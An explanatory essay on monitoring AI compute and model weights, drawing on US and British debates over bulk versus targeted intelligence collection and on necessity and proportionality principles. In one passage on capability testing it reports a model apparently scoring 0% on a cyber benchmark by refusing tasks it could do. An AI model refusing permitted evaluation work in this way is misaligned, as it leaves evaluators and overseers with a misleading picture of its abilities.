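# Targeted and broad monitoring of AI compute and model weights

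## What can be monitored, and by whom

Monitoring compute, or computing power, means watching the computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The usual aim is to learn who is building a model that could do large-scale harm, early enough for a government to act. A related practice tracks finished models, which are files that people can copy like any others. As in older disputes over surveillance, both practices raise the question of whether monitoring can be limited to the few firms and machines that matter or must also cover many that pose no threat.

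The idea of monitoring computing hardware goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It observed that governments already monitor fissile material and chemical plants to enforce weapons agreements, and suggested that computing hardware might be monitored in the same way, through a public or semi-public database of where the world's computing power is located. The proposal consists largely of questions, including whether to count video game consoles, which made up a large share of all computing but had little role in AI, and whether some other input to AI would be easier to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that no other input would be easier to monitor. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a government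 can find, count and withhold, and very few companies make the best ones.

### From a data centre to a file

On 6 October 2026 the French company Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far. It had trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. These chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally designed for drawing images and perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. No single chip can hold a model of this size, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, linked closely enough to work on one computation.

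A cluster of AI chips is hard to overlook because it needs so much power. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* describes a site Mistral planned near Paris with 44 megawatts of capacity for 13,800 chips. At that ratio, the 3,800-chip cluster for Mistral Large 4 would need about 12 megawatts, even though Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* calls it extremely small.

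The model is a list of numbers called parameters or weights, about a trillion of them for Large 4. A training run, the computation that produces the model, starts with more or less random values for these numbers. The chips run a stretch of text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, calculate which way to move each number to improve the prediction, and move it slightly. They repeat this over trillions of words.

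Engineers measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, two to predict the token and four to correct the model. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models consist of sub-networks, only some of which run at each step. Large 4 has 128 sub-networks but uses only four at each step, plus one that is always on, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so roughly 50 billion of its trillion parameters are in use at once.

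DeepSeek-V3, an older Chinese model built on the same principle, makes a good worked example because *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists its figures in full. It has 37 billion active parameters, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days if every chip ran throughout. Each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. An observer who knows the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of days can reverse this calculation to estimate the total FLOP without seeing any of the training text.

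Inference, running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, takes far less compute per use than training. It skips the correction step, so it uses about two FLOP per active parameter per token. At that rate, the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3 could produce about 44 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Journal du Net reports that one compressed copy of Large 4 needs only four to eight recent Nvidia chips. The total across all users is still very large, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

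A model's weights are the list of numbers as it stands when training ends. At one byte per number, Large 4's weights fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. After three more weeks of training, Mistral published them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That made Large 4 an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Mistral advertises that customers can run and customise the model on their own machines. Adapting a model takes much less compute than making one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a version of Meta's Llama whose adaptation for Southeast Asian languages took about 76,000 chip-hours. That is under 3% of DeepSeek-V3's total, though on somewhat different chips.

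### Why a chip does not show danger

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as give substantial help with biological weapons or carry out autonomous cyberattacks. An inspector could examine all 3,800 of Mistral's chips and not learn whether Large 4 has one, because the same chips, running for the same number of days, could have produced a model that is good at translation and useless for hacking. The difference comes from the training data and methods, and people discover it by testing or using the model.

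Even tests can mislead, because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do. In one test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral's Large 4 preview scored 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Astra's score almost certainly reflects refusal rather than a lack of skill, since it declined some of the tasks and scored 37% to Large 4's 16% on another of the firm's cyber tests.

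The risk from a model depends on how it is used as much as on how capable it is. Defenders and attackers both reproduce security flaws, and most of the computation is the same whether they mean to fix the flaw or exploit it, so observing hardware can at best give grounds for a closer look. During the preview, Mistral automatically blocked malicious requests from the public but gave selected security firms and state bodies the same model with lighter moderation. According to news.at, Mistral claims that the released version refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests but admits that the model could make real attacks easier. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model, and Sastry and colleagues note that inexpensive changes after training can make a model less safe.

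### Five levels of access

A monitor might learn about a computation at any of five levels of detail, each revealing more than the one before.

| Level | What the monitor learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | Where the chips are, and roughly how many | Satellite images and power permits point to a new 44-megawatt site near Paris |
| 2. Customer | Who uses them | A cloud company's records name the start-up that rents 2,000 chips |
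| 3. Volume | How much they compute | Billing data show 2.8 million chip-hours in two months, enough to train a DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4. Type of work | Whether they are training a model, running one or doing something else | The chips are busy day and night but exchange little traffic with the internet, which suggests training |
| 5. Contents | The data, code, weights, questions and answers | A provider reads a request and finds that it asks for working malware |

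A data centre's location alone reveals little about AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not identify the models on it, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. The customer's name adds a good deal, because most developers rent their chips and work on them remotely. The level 4 example comes from *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), which notes that a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data from on-site storage. A monitor sees what people wrote only at level 5, the level at which Mistral screened requests to its preview.

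The levels measure depth, which is how much the monitoring reveals about each person or firm. They do not measure breadth, which is how many people, firms or machines the monitoring covers other than its targets. A target is anyone or anything the monitor has a stated reason to watch. A register of every AI chip in the world would be broad but shallow, whereas reading every request from one suspected weapons maker would be deep but narrow.

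### Who could do the watching

A regulator mostly depends on what companies report. In October 2023, a US executive order required firms with large clusters to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power, and required developers to notify the government of training runs above a set amount of compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports can reach level 3 fairly easily. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of these reports would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and foreign spies.

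Cloud companies already have much of this information because they need it to bill customers. According to Heim and colleagues, an operator can see the number and type of chips a customer uses, the hours of use and the volume of internet traffic. That covers levels 1 to 3 and allows a guess at level 4. A government could also require cloud companies to establish who a customer is before serving them, as banks must through know-your-customer checks. However, Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres, and a run like that has no outside operator who could be asked about it.

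A chipmaker knows its first buyers but can easily lose track of a chip after it is resold. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry to which makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, perhaps with a unique identifier in every chip. Chipmakers could also build controls into the hardware. Brundage and colleagues imagined a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original.

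An intelligence agency can monitor a firm without the firm's cooperation. It can study satellite images, intercept communications or recruit an insider, at home or abroad, as its country's law allows. With enough effort, it might reach any of the five levels. The firm may never find out, and so may never have a chance to object.

Inspectors from a rival state are the most speculative of the possible monitors. They would come under a treaty, such as one banning training runs above a certain size, and would want proof that the host was complying. The host would want to reveal only that proof, because its data centres also hold commercial and military secrets. Much would therefore depend on whether inspectors could reach level 4 without going on to level 5.

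### The argument for narrow monitoring

Advocates of compute governance generally want to watch large facilities and leave everyone else alone. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all computing that has nothing to do with AI. Heim and colleagues expect that customer checks would place almost no privacy burden on consumers if they applied only to direct buyers of large amounts of compute. Neither paper sets out, as a single argument, why watching so little would be enough. A reconstruction from this literature has four premises:

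1. Dangerous capabilities take far more compute than ordinary users have.
2. That compute sits in few places, and a monitor can find them.
3. A monitor can establish the type of work done there without reading its contents.
4. The resulting weights stay where a monitor can watch them.

Therefore, watching a few facilities is enough.

The first premise rests on the record of the past decade and a half. Heim and colleagues estimate that the compute used for leading models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and the most capable general-purpose models have tended to be those that used the most compute. They limit the claim to general-purpose models. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed human experts with less than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. If dangerous systems in general needed so little compute, a monitor would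 also have to look at university labs and small firms.

The size of the machines and the small number of companies that make and host them support the second premise. If that premise were false, a monitor might know exactly what kind of cluster to look for and still have to search everywhere.

The third premise limits how deep the monitoring goes. A large data centre serves many customers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. If the monitor could not tell a training run from a weather forecast by outside signs such as power use and network traffic, it would have to open everyone's files. Heim and colleagues offer their observation about internet traffic as a reason for optimism, and Sastry and colleagues include "privacy-preserving workload monitoring" among the mechanisms they explore.

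No one in this literature quite asserts the fourth premise. A monitor who watches only a few facilities needs the weights to stay within view, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model somewhere else. Sastry and colleagues write that a single copy of a model is extremely difficult to trace, and that developers may share weights or thieves may steal them. They conclude that governments should regulate the making of models as well as their use. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, sees the difficulty of controlling copies as an advantage of open weights. He told Journal du Net that it is much harder to cut off access to a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet.

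## The difference between targeted and bulk collection

Whether monitoring a few facilities counts as targeted depends on what information the monitor keeps and whom it concerns. The usual ways of deciding this come from disputes over the collection of phone calls and emails.

### Two definitions

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its surveillance programmes. President Obama responded in January 2014 with Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), the *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (White House, 2014). It governs intelligence gathered from electronic signals such as calls and emails, and defines bulk collection as the authorised collection of large quantities of such data "without the use of discriminants". Discriminants are criteria for selecting what to keep, such as a phone number or a search term.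 Collection that uses them is, by implication, targeted. President Biden's executive order *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Federal Register, 2022) repeats the definition almost word for word.

Obama also asked whether software could let agencies replace bulk collection with targeted collection. A committee of the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, took up the question and criticized the definition of bulk collection in PPD-28. Its report, *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), gives two cases that the definition misclassifies. If the selection rule is "Syria", the collection counts as targeted, even though it covers vast numbers of people of no interest. If an agency records all the traffic on a line that only one person uses, the collection counts as bulk, because the agency needed no selection rule. The second criticism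 is a little unfair, since the definition also requires "large quantities" of data. The first is still a serious problem, because an agency can always write some selection rule.

The committee proposed to look at the result instead. Collection is bulk if a significant portion of the data kept has nothing to do with current targets, and otherwise it is targeted. As a formula:

share not about targets = items kept that do not concern a current target ÷ all items kept

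Suppose a "Syria" rule keeps two million calls, of which 4,000 involve a target. The other 99.8% do not, so the collection is bulk. The classification depends on this share, not on the total collected. A million messages from one target's accounts would be targeted collection, while a thousand from accounts picked at random would be bulk.

The National Research Council does not say how large a share is "significant", and admits that this makes its definition imprecise. It describes targeted and bulk collection as a continuum with no clear dividing line. A lawyer might therefore prefer Obama's version, because a court can check whether a selection rule existed, whereas someone has to go through the data to estimate the share. The Council's measure is better for comparing programmes than for deciding whether an official broke a rule.

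Whether collection seems targeted can also depend on whether one counts messages or people. In one of the National Research Council's examples, an agency finds an email address on an arrested terrorist's phone and keeps all email to or from it. If the person using that address wrote to 200 people, every email kept involves a target, but 200 of the 201 people in the collection are not targets. The Council calls this targeted, though it concedes that many of the correspondents may have no intelligence value. Breadth, the number of non-targets that monitoring covers, therefore has to be counted separately.

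### From signal to finding

The National Research Council divides signals intelligence into five steps. Suppose an agency wants calls from France to Yemen.

1. Extract. The agency takes a signal from a source, such as an optical fibre, and decodes it into separate calls and messages.
2. Filter. Software compares each item with the selection rule, here "from France to Yemen", and discards whatever does not match. If there is no rule, it discards nothing.
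3. Store. The agency puts the remaining items in a government database, usually together with items from other sources.
4. Query. An analyst starts from a "seed", such as a phone number with a link to a possible threat, and searches for the numbers it called, then perhaps for the numbers those called.
5. Disseminate. The analyst sends the findings to other analysts and to policymakers, normally hiding the names of Americans until a reader gives a valid reason for needing them.

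Under the Council's definition, data counts as collected only at the third step, once the agency has stored it for more than a few hours. An agent could once tap a single person's landline at the telephone exchange, but a modern fibre mixes many people's traffic, so a machine has to process everyone's messages to find one person's. If extraction counted as collection, almost any interception would therefore be bulk, and the term would no longer distinguish a search for one email address from a copy of the whole cable.

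A critic can reply that the intrusion has already happened by then. The National Research Council acknowledges the view that capturing the signal violates privacy regardless of what happens afterwards, but takes no position on it. The critic's case gets stronger as filters become more sophisticated. Matching a phone number involves no understanding of what anyone said, but the committee also discusses running speech recognition on calls that pass a first test that requires less computation, then analysing their meaning before deciding what to keep. If a machine listened to every call in a country and kept one in a million, nearly all of them from real targets, the collection would be targeted under the Council's definition. People who knew about it might still watch what they said on the phone, and they would have to trust that nobody had changed the filter.

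Existing definitions and rules partly answer this objection. Some programs process everyone's data, save a result such as a map of who contacts whom, and delete the original records. The National Research Council treats this as a variant of bulk collection if much of the saved map concerns non-targets. Obama exempted all data temporarily acquired to help targeted collection from his limits on bulk data. Biden narrowed that exemption. Under his order in the Federal Register, it applies only if the agency uses the data just for the initial technical phase, keeps it no longer than that phase takes, and then deletes it.

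Judging collection by what is stored is a sensible way to tell who ends up in government files, but it can miss people whose messages a machine examined without storing them. The same dispute over whether monitoring is targeted or bulk would arise if a device in a data centre inspected every customer's computation but reported only the large training runs.

### Questions about the past

The committee's main finding, Conclusion 1, is that no software can fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past once a new target appears. The reasoning depends little on technology. If an agency learns on Monday that a man is planning an attack, it can keep his calls from Monday onwards. It has his calls from last month only if it was already keeping them, before it had any reason to target him. In the National Research Council's example, a country without nuclear weapons suddenly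 tests one. An agency that had targeted the country's leaders may find evidence of their intentions in its files, but it will probably not find the network of suppliers unless it had collected in bulk.

Other methods can recover some of the data that targeted collection misses. Phone companies may still have their own records. Software can also add targets quickly enough that, if a target calls a stranger who immediately calls someone else, the filter catches the second call. According to the National Research Council, such methods fail if the past event was unique or if investigators cannot wait for new data. Bulk collection also has gaps. The NSA's programme of domestic phone records, which began in 2006, collected only a small percentage of the call records that phone companies held.

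Conclusion 1 does not establish that agencies should collect in bulk, or that past bulk programmes were justified. The committee declined to weigh the information lost by not collecting in bulk against the gain in privacy.

### Controlling use

Agencies that keep bulk data can limit how people use it. Obama restricted its use to six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and weapons of mass destruction. The National Research Council describes a three-part technical system for enforcing such limits.

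The first is isolation, which means keeping the data in a closed system that can be reached only by sending a query to a program called the guard. The system can even run on physically separate machines, but the isolation fails if the guard lets the wrong thing through, so the committee wants the guard's software to be as simple as possible.

The guard also restricts queries. It might automatically approve a request for every number that contacted a known target in the past month, and pass harder cases to a person. In the domestic phone-records programme, analysts could start a search from a number only if there was reasonable and articulable suspicion that it was linked to a foreign terrorist organisation. Fewer than 300 identifiers met that standard in 2012, according to the National Research Council, though the database covered far more people.

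Finally, the guard logs every query and its results, and auditors check the log. The log has to be isolated as well, or someone could alter it. The committee also recommends sending forbidden queries into the running system to see whether it catches them.

None of this stops authorised analysts from misusing the data they see. The National Research Council mentions about a dozen incidents in which NSA analysts looked up their romantic partners, and notes that such controls mainly constrain analysts and others without authority. Unclear rules can also lead to improper searches. For several years, NSA analysts searched the domestic phone records without the required suspicion because the agency and the court that oversaw it understood the word "archive" differently.

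A later programme shows that a safeguard can have little effect. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 left call records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those it needed. PCLOB, the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reports that the NSA had to promptly destroy any records it determined to contain no foreign intelligence, but destroyed none under that rule. The duty applied only after someone had judged that a record contained no foreign intelligence, so the agency had little reason to check. The board thought other controls did more to help reduce the privacy risks, including training for people with access, audits of queries and a general five-year limit on keeping records.

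Controls on use reduce how much of a database people look at, but they do not change the share of it that concerns non-targets, so even strict controls do not make a bulk database targeted.

### Three ways to monitor compute

The Council wrote about communications, but applying its measure requires only a set of records and a list of targets. It also applies the distinction to business records and notes that a target can be a computer. The three cases below use invented figures. In each, the government says it is watching because of either the training of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) or a specific suspicion about a customer.

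| What the government keeps | Share not about targets | Under PPD-28 | Under the National Research Council's definition | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A register of 400 large clusters, 40 of which train frontier models | 360 of 400, or 90% | Targeted | Bulk | 1 (location) |
| Ten reports a year on runs above a very high compute threshold, nine of which concern frontier models | 1 of 10, or 10% | Targeted | Targeted | 4 (type of work) |
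| Five years of usage logs on 50,000 cloud customers, none of them suspects when the government stores the logs | 50,000 of 50,000, or 100% | Bulk | Bulk | 3 (volume) |

The register has the same problem as the "Syria" example. It counts as targeted under PPD-28 because "large cluster" is a selection rule, even though nine in ten of its entries are for machines that do other work, such as weather forecasting.

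The second programme stays targeted only while the threshold is high. If a lower threshold brought in 200 reports, still with only nine on frontier models, the share of reports on other models would rise to 95.5%, and changing one number in the law would have made the programme bulk. Developers also do the filtering, so the government learns nothing about runs below the threshold but has to trust developers to report those above it.

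Conclusion 1 matters most for the usage logs. Suppose that 25 of the 50,000 customers come under suspicion during the five years. Investigators would want to know how many chips each of them had rented two or three years earlier, and a log started on the day of suspicion would not include that information. The drawback of logging everyone from the start is that it also creates records of the 49,975 customers who never come under suspicion.

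The classification changes if the cloud companies keep the logs and the government asks only about suspects. The National Research Council counts data as collected only when the government stores it, so nothing is collected until an answer to a query enters a government database. Anderson (2016), then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, contrasted this with a broader definition in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*. Under that definition, a power to have data kept in bulk for the authorities to search is a bulk power even if private companies store the data. Anderson pointed out that British authorities were about to get a system for searching several companies' databases at once, which would work partly like a single government database.

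Leaving logs with companies has advantages. The National Research Council observes that a company may have no incentive to break the rules and that a breach at one company exposes only part of the data. It also warns of new privacy risks if a government forces companies to collect data they otherwise would not. For compute, this suggests distinguishing records that companies already keep from records the law requires them to keep. Cloud companies keep billing records anyway, so a government that asks for one suspect's bill is not meaningfully collecting in bulk. If the law makes every company keep detailed logs for five years in case the government wants them, the broader definition of bulk collection fits better, because the logs are kept for the government's use.

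### Breadth and depth

The register is a shallow form of bulk collection, since it reveals little about the 360 non-target clusters beyond an address and an approximate number of chips. Collection would be targeted but deep if inspectors with good reason to suspect one developer spent a month reading its code, training data and internal messages. Most firms would prefer being listed in the register to being inspected this way.

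A programme's breadth and depth can increase independently. If the government added each cluster's monthly computing volume to the register, it would monitor the same clusters more deeply. It could instead broaden the monitoring without deepening it by adding small university clusters and recording only their addresses. The word "bulk" describes only the share of a programme's records that concerns non-targets, so people who use it to mean "intrusive" will misjudge both the register and the inspection.

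Detailed collection from a narrow target can still gather a great deal of information about bystanders. An inspector who copies a single developer's training data and model logs may obtain text by millions of people, along with the questions users asked the finished model.

### Person, facility or activity

All these shares depend on what the target is. In intelligence work the target is usually a person or a group, but the National Research Council allows for others. It suggests that monitoring the communications of an army's officers might count as targeted if the agency collected from nobody else. It also discusses rules that select a topic, such as every web search for "sarin", and notes that only a handful of the people searching would be of real interest. Lawfare's *NSA, CIA, and FBI Implementation of PPD-28* describes agency procedures that let staff narrow collection to specific "targets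 or topics".

For compute, whether collection is targeted or bulk can depend on how the target is defined. Suppose a government keeps usage records on all 500 customers of a cloud data centre, five of which train frontier models (the figures are again invented). If the target is the facility, every record concerns it and the collection is targeted. If the targets are the five firms, the other 495 customers are not targets and the collection is bulk. If the target is the activity of frontier training, the government could keep only the records of those runs and discard the rest. That would also be targeted, but software would first have to examine every customer's computations, which raises the dispute over filtering again.

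A government could therefore label a bulk programme as targeted by defining the target broadly enough. In Britain, one bill offered agencies both bulk powers and "targeted thematic" warrants for hacking into devices. In the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016), a speaker recalled Anderson's comment that the thematic warrants were so broad that they offered another way to hack in bulk, with fewer safeguards. The police could also use these warrants, including for purposes other than national security.

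The facility is still a reasonable target in some cases. Computertrends reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres, so a record of that cluster would cover one firm and largely one activity. A shared data centre serves many firms with different activities, and treating the building as the target hides the 495 other customers. It is fairer to count the smallest unit that the records identify, which is customers if the records name them and buildings if they list only buildings.

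Someone still has to decide whether the ability to train a frontier model is reason enough to watch a cluster. If that ability is enough, all 400 clusters in the register are targets, and the register counts as targeted collection. If the government needs evidence of actual training, there are only 40 targets, and it has to find them first. The National Research Council notes that agencies often use bulk collection to learn where to direct targeted collection. A government that wanted to watch only the 40 would probably start by compiling the register.

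## When collecting intelligence is justified

Philosophers, courts and review boards usually judge intelligence collection by three principles: necessity, proportionality and discrimination. Knowing whether a programme is bulk or targeted is not enough to decide whether a government should run it. The register of large clusters might be worth having even though it is bulk, and a targeted inspection of one developer might be indefensible.

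*Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (Miller, 2021) gives an example of an act that is necessary but disproportionate. A pickpocket is running away, and a police officer can stop him only by shooting him in the leg or shooting him dead. Shooting him in the leg is necessary because it is the least harmful way to stop him, but it is disproportionate because a stolen wallet does not justify a gunshot wound. The principle of discrimination limits whom the officer may harm, so she may not shoot a passer-by, however useful that would be.

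### The analogy with war

All three principles come from just war theory, the body of thought about when states may fight and how. Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, adapts it into six conditions for intelligence:

- Just cause: the threat is serious enough to justify the harm the collection might do.
- Authority: someone who legitimately represents the political community approves it.
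- Intention: the agency uses the method for its stated purpose, not for some other political or economic end.
- Proportionality: the expected gains outweigh the expected harm.
- Last resort: the agency tries less harmful methods before more harmful ones.
- Discrimination: the agency distinguishes legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

Miller thinks the analogy with war is a poor fit because war should be a last resort, whereas intelligence should come first. A government has to know something about a threat before it can decide whether to fight, impose sanctions or negotiate. An agency also cannot fully weigh an operation in advance, because it does not yet know what the operation will find. Suppose it sends an informant to find out whether a terrorist group can build a radiological bomb. He learns that it cannot, and the group murders him. In hindsight there was no threat to justify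 the risk, but the agency could not have known that without sending him or someone like him.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because by "last resort" Bellaby means that an agency should start with mild methods and move up a "ladder of escalation" to harsher ones as evidence of a threat accumulates. Monitoring can therefore come first, as long as it starts with mild methods. Miller also objects that an agency can estimate how intrusive a method is but not what it will learn by using it.

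The same difficulty affects compute, because a government cannot show that a training run is dangerous before it knows the run exists. Applying the ladder to the five levels of access suggests that a government should start by finding out where the chips are and perhaps who uses them, and read contents only once it has evidence against someone in particular.

### Necessity

For Miller, a method is necessary if it serves the goal and is the least harmful of the methods that would work. If an officer could learn what he needs about a suspect from either phone metadata (who called whom, and when) or cameras hidden in the suspect's home, he should use the metadata.

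Lawyers often use the word "necessary" more broadly than philosophers do. Fussey and Murray explain in *Bulk Surveillance in the Digital Age* that European human rights law treats surveillance as "necessary in a democratic society" only if it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. A lawyer who calls a programme necessary may therefore be making a stronger claim than a philosopher who does.

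The NSA's domestic phone-records programme, often called Section 215 after the part of the USA PATRIOT Act that the government relied on, failed even the philosopher's version. About every 90 days, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court renewed an order that made certain phone companies hand over nearly all their call records, though not what anyone said. In 2014 PCLOB reviewed the programme's results using classified briefings and documents, and Anderson quotes its findings. The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack.

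The programme gave investigators some useful extra leads on the contacts of known suspects, and it could show that a foreign plot had no American connection. However, PCLOB found that the leads largely duplicated what the FBI gathered by itself. A separate review group appointed by President Obama concluded that investigators could readily have obtained the same information in time through conventional orders. The FBI's director also expected the replacement system, in which phone companies keep the records, to work at least as well as the central database. This suggests that the government had not needed its own copy of the records.

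### Why British bulk powers fared better

In 2016 Anderson reached a much more favourable verdict on Britain's bulk powers. The government had asked him to assess the operational case for four powers in a bill then before Parliament. His security-cleared team studied about 60 cases supplied by MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The team questioned some 85 officials and asked for internal documents, including any that undermined the agencies' claims. It also considered whether less intrusive methods could have achieved the same results.

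| Power | What the agencies get | Evidence Anderson had | Verdict on the operational case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Messages and calls in transit, and data about them | 13 cases, including a kidnapping in Afghanistan | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Records from communications companies of who contacted whom, when and where | 25 cases, including live attack plans | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Large files about many people, such as passport records | Cases that included identifying suspects and protecting major events | Proven |
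| Bulk equipment interference | Data obtained by hacking on a large scale | No past use, only hypothetical cases and examples of narrower hacking | Distinct, but not yet proven |

In the Afghan case, GCHQ used intercepted communications data to locate the hostages within 72 hours. It then read messages that revealed an immediate threat to their lives, and soldiers rescued them. Anderson thought it highly likely that at least one hostage would have died without bulk interception. In another case, GCHQ used bulk data to sort through about 1,600 leads after terrorist attacks in France. Targeted warrants would often have failed in such cases, because foreign phone companies may refuse to help or take too long, and because pieces of a single message can travel by different routes.

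The British powers did better partly because the agencies collected more kinds of data and could do more with it. The US database held call records, and analysts could use it only to trace contacts outward from a number already under suspicion. British bulk acquisition could also cover emails, texts and phone locations, and the law did not require suspicion before a search. MI5 made 20,042 applications to see bulk communications data in 2015, while the NSA searched a few hundred numbers in 2012. British agencies also used the data for purposes such as counter-espionage, while PCLOB's mandate covered only counterterrorism.

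The American limits on searches protected privacy, but they also made the database less useful and so harder to justify. If a government collects records on everyone but hardly uses them, people still bear the risk of leaks and misuse and get little security in return.

The two reviews also measured success differently. PCLOB looked for a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Anderson considered this too simple, because successful operations usually draw on many sources. He looked for a significant contribution to any stage of the work, including early stages such as deciding which leads to pursue. The US programme might have done a little better by his measure, since it helped investigators discard false leads. It would probably still have failed, because investigators could easily have obtained the same information in other ways.

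### What critics reply

Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties group, argues that the review found an operational case without testing whether the powers were necessary. It also questions the choice of reviewers. Security clearance can take six months, much longer than the review lasted, so the government could choose only from people who already had it. Many of those people had current or recent ties to the state.

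Miller objects to the necessity standard. Anderson wrote that alternatives to bulk powers, where they existed, were often less effective, more dangerous, more intrusive, slower or more resource-intensive. If an agency can call a power necessary merely because the alternative would take more staff or money, the standard rules out very little.

Liberty's complaint about necessity goes too far, since the review did examine alternatives. Liberty had suggested one of them, contact chaining, in which analysts start from a known suspect and follow his contacts. In the case at issue, extremists were switching between several means of communication to hide their activity. Anderson found that contact chaining would have missed an email address that bulk interception revealed, because chaining follows contacts who use the same form of communication.

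A better objection is that the agencies chose the cases. Successes can show that a power is sometimes useful, but not how often it fails or wastes analysts' time. Anderson accepted that success stories were not enough, so he also asked for internal documents. But he found that the agencies had done little to measure how often bulk interception failed, perhaps because its value seemed obvious to them. Fussey and Murray add that outsiders can hardly check claims that bulk powers are useful, because much of the evidence is secret and it is hard to isolate what bulk data contributed to any one operation.

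William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, argued that bulk collection makes agencies worse at their job by overwhelming analysts with data. Anderson saw no sign of this at GCHQ, which filters out most material before analysts see it, but he agreed that agencies work better when they quickly reduce the amount they have to analyse. Thousands of reports on ordinary training runs could similarly overwhelm a regulator with a small staff.

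### Proportionality

The British review did not cover proportionality, which the government left to Parliament. Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, defines surveillance as proportionate if the good it does is at least as great as the harm. In symbols:

net benefit = good done − harm done

Surveillance is proportionate if it is at least as good, on balance, as doing nothing. That condition is easy to meet when the stakes are high. In Thomsen's example, police are hunting a serial killer and want to put hidden cameras and microphones in every public space in the city. Preventing more murders might outweigh even that intrusion. But the police have already narrowed the list to a handful of suspects and could follow them instead, so a court should refuse.

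Cases like this seem to call for two separate tests, but Thomsen argues that a well-designed necessity test makes the proportionality test redundant. The argument has three steps:

1. A necessity test should compare methods that achieve the goal to different degrees. Otherwise, a tiny gain in effectiveness could justify any amount of extra harm.
2. At the limit, the options include one that does nothing to achieve the goal, with a net benefit of zero.
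3. The test selects the option with the highest net benefit. That option must score at least zero, so it is automatically proportionate.

Miller calls shooting the pickpocket in the leg necessary because he takes stopping the thief as a fixed goal. If letting the thief go is one of the options, it is better than shooting him, and the shot fails the necessity test too. Thomsen does not claim that passing this test is enough to make surveillance permissible. Many philosophers would also require a just cause or good intentions.

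The logic is sound, but keeping proportionality separate has a practical benefit. An agency that applies for a new power has usually already decided to pursue the goal, so it compares ways of getting the information and may never consider going without it. Thomsen also sees some use for a separate check as a quick way to discard bad proposals before the full comparison. PCLOB made a judgement about proportionality in the case of the phone records. It agreed that ruling out false leads had some value, but doubted that Americans should accept routine collection of all their call records for the sake of cases that involved no threat.

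People also disagree about which benefits to weigh against the harms. Bellaby counts every harm but only benefits directly related to the just cause. Thomsen rejects a similar restriction with an example about war. If a country could justifiably fight either of two humanitarian wars, and one would also open trade routes that lift its people out of poverty, the trade is surely a reason to prefer that war. For compute monitoring, Bellaby's rule seems safer. A register of foreign clusters might also reveal rival companies' plans, and an agency that could count this as a benefit could easily defend a register that did little for security.

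Harms are hard to count as well, partly because they extend beyond the people in the files. Fussey and Murray point out that a quick search of stored communications data could identify everyone who attended a protest and contacted a particular opposition group. People who know this may stay away from protests. Miller worries about "function creep", in which officials collect data for one purpose and then use it for others, and about a gradual loss of trust and of individuals' independence from the state. Each new use may do little harm, so an agency that assesses each use separately can miss the total harm.

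### Building a database and searching it

Miller therefore assesses the decision to set up a database separately from each decision to search it. Even if the database is justified, a particular search of it may not be. It may be reasonable to search for a known terrorist's contacts, but that does not show that the agency should have collected everyone's records beforehand. Defending the database would require weighing the combined benefits of all its searches against the total harm to everyone whose data it holds.

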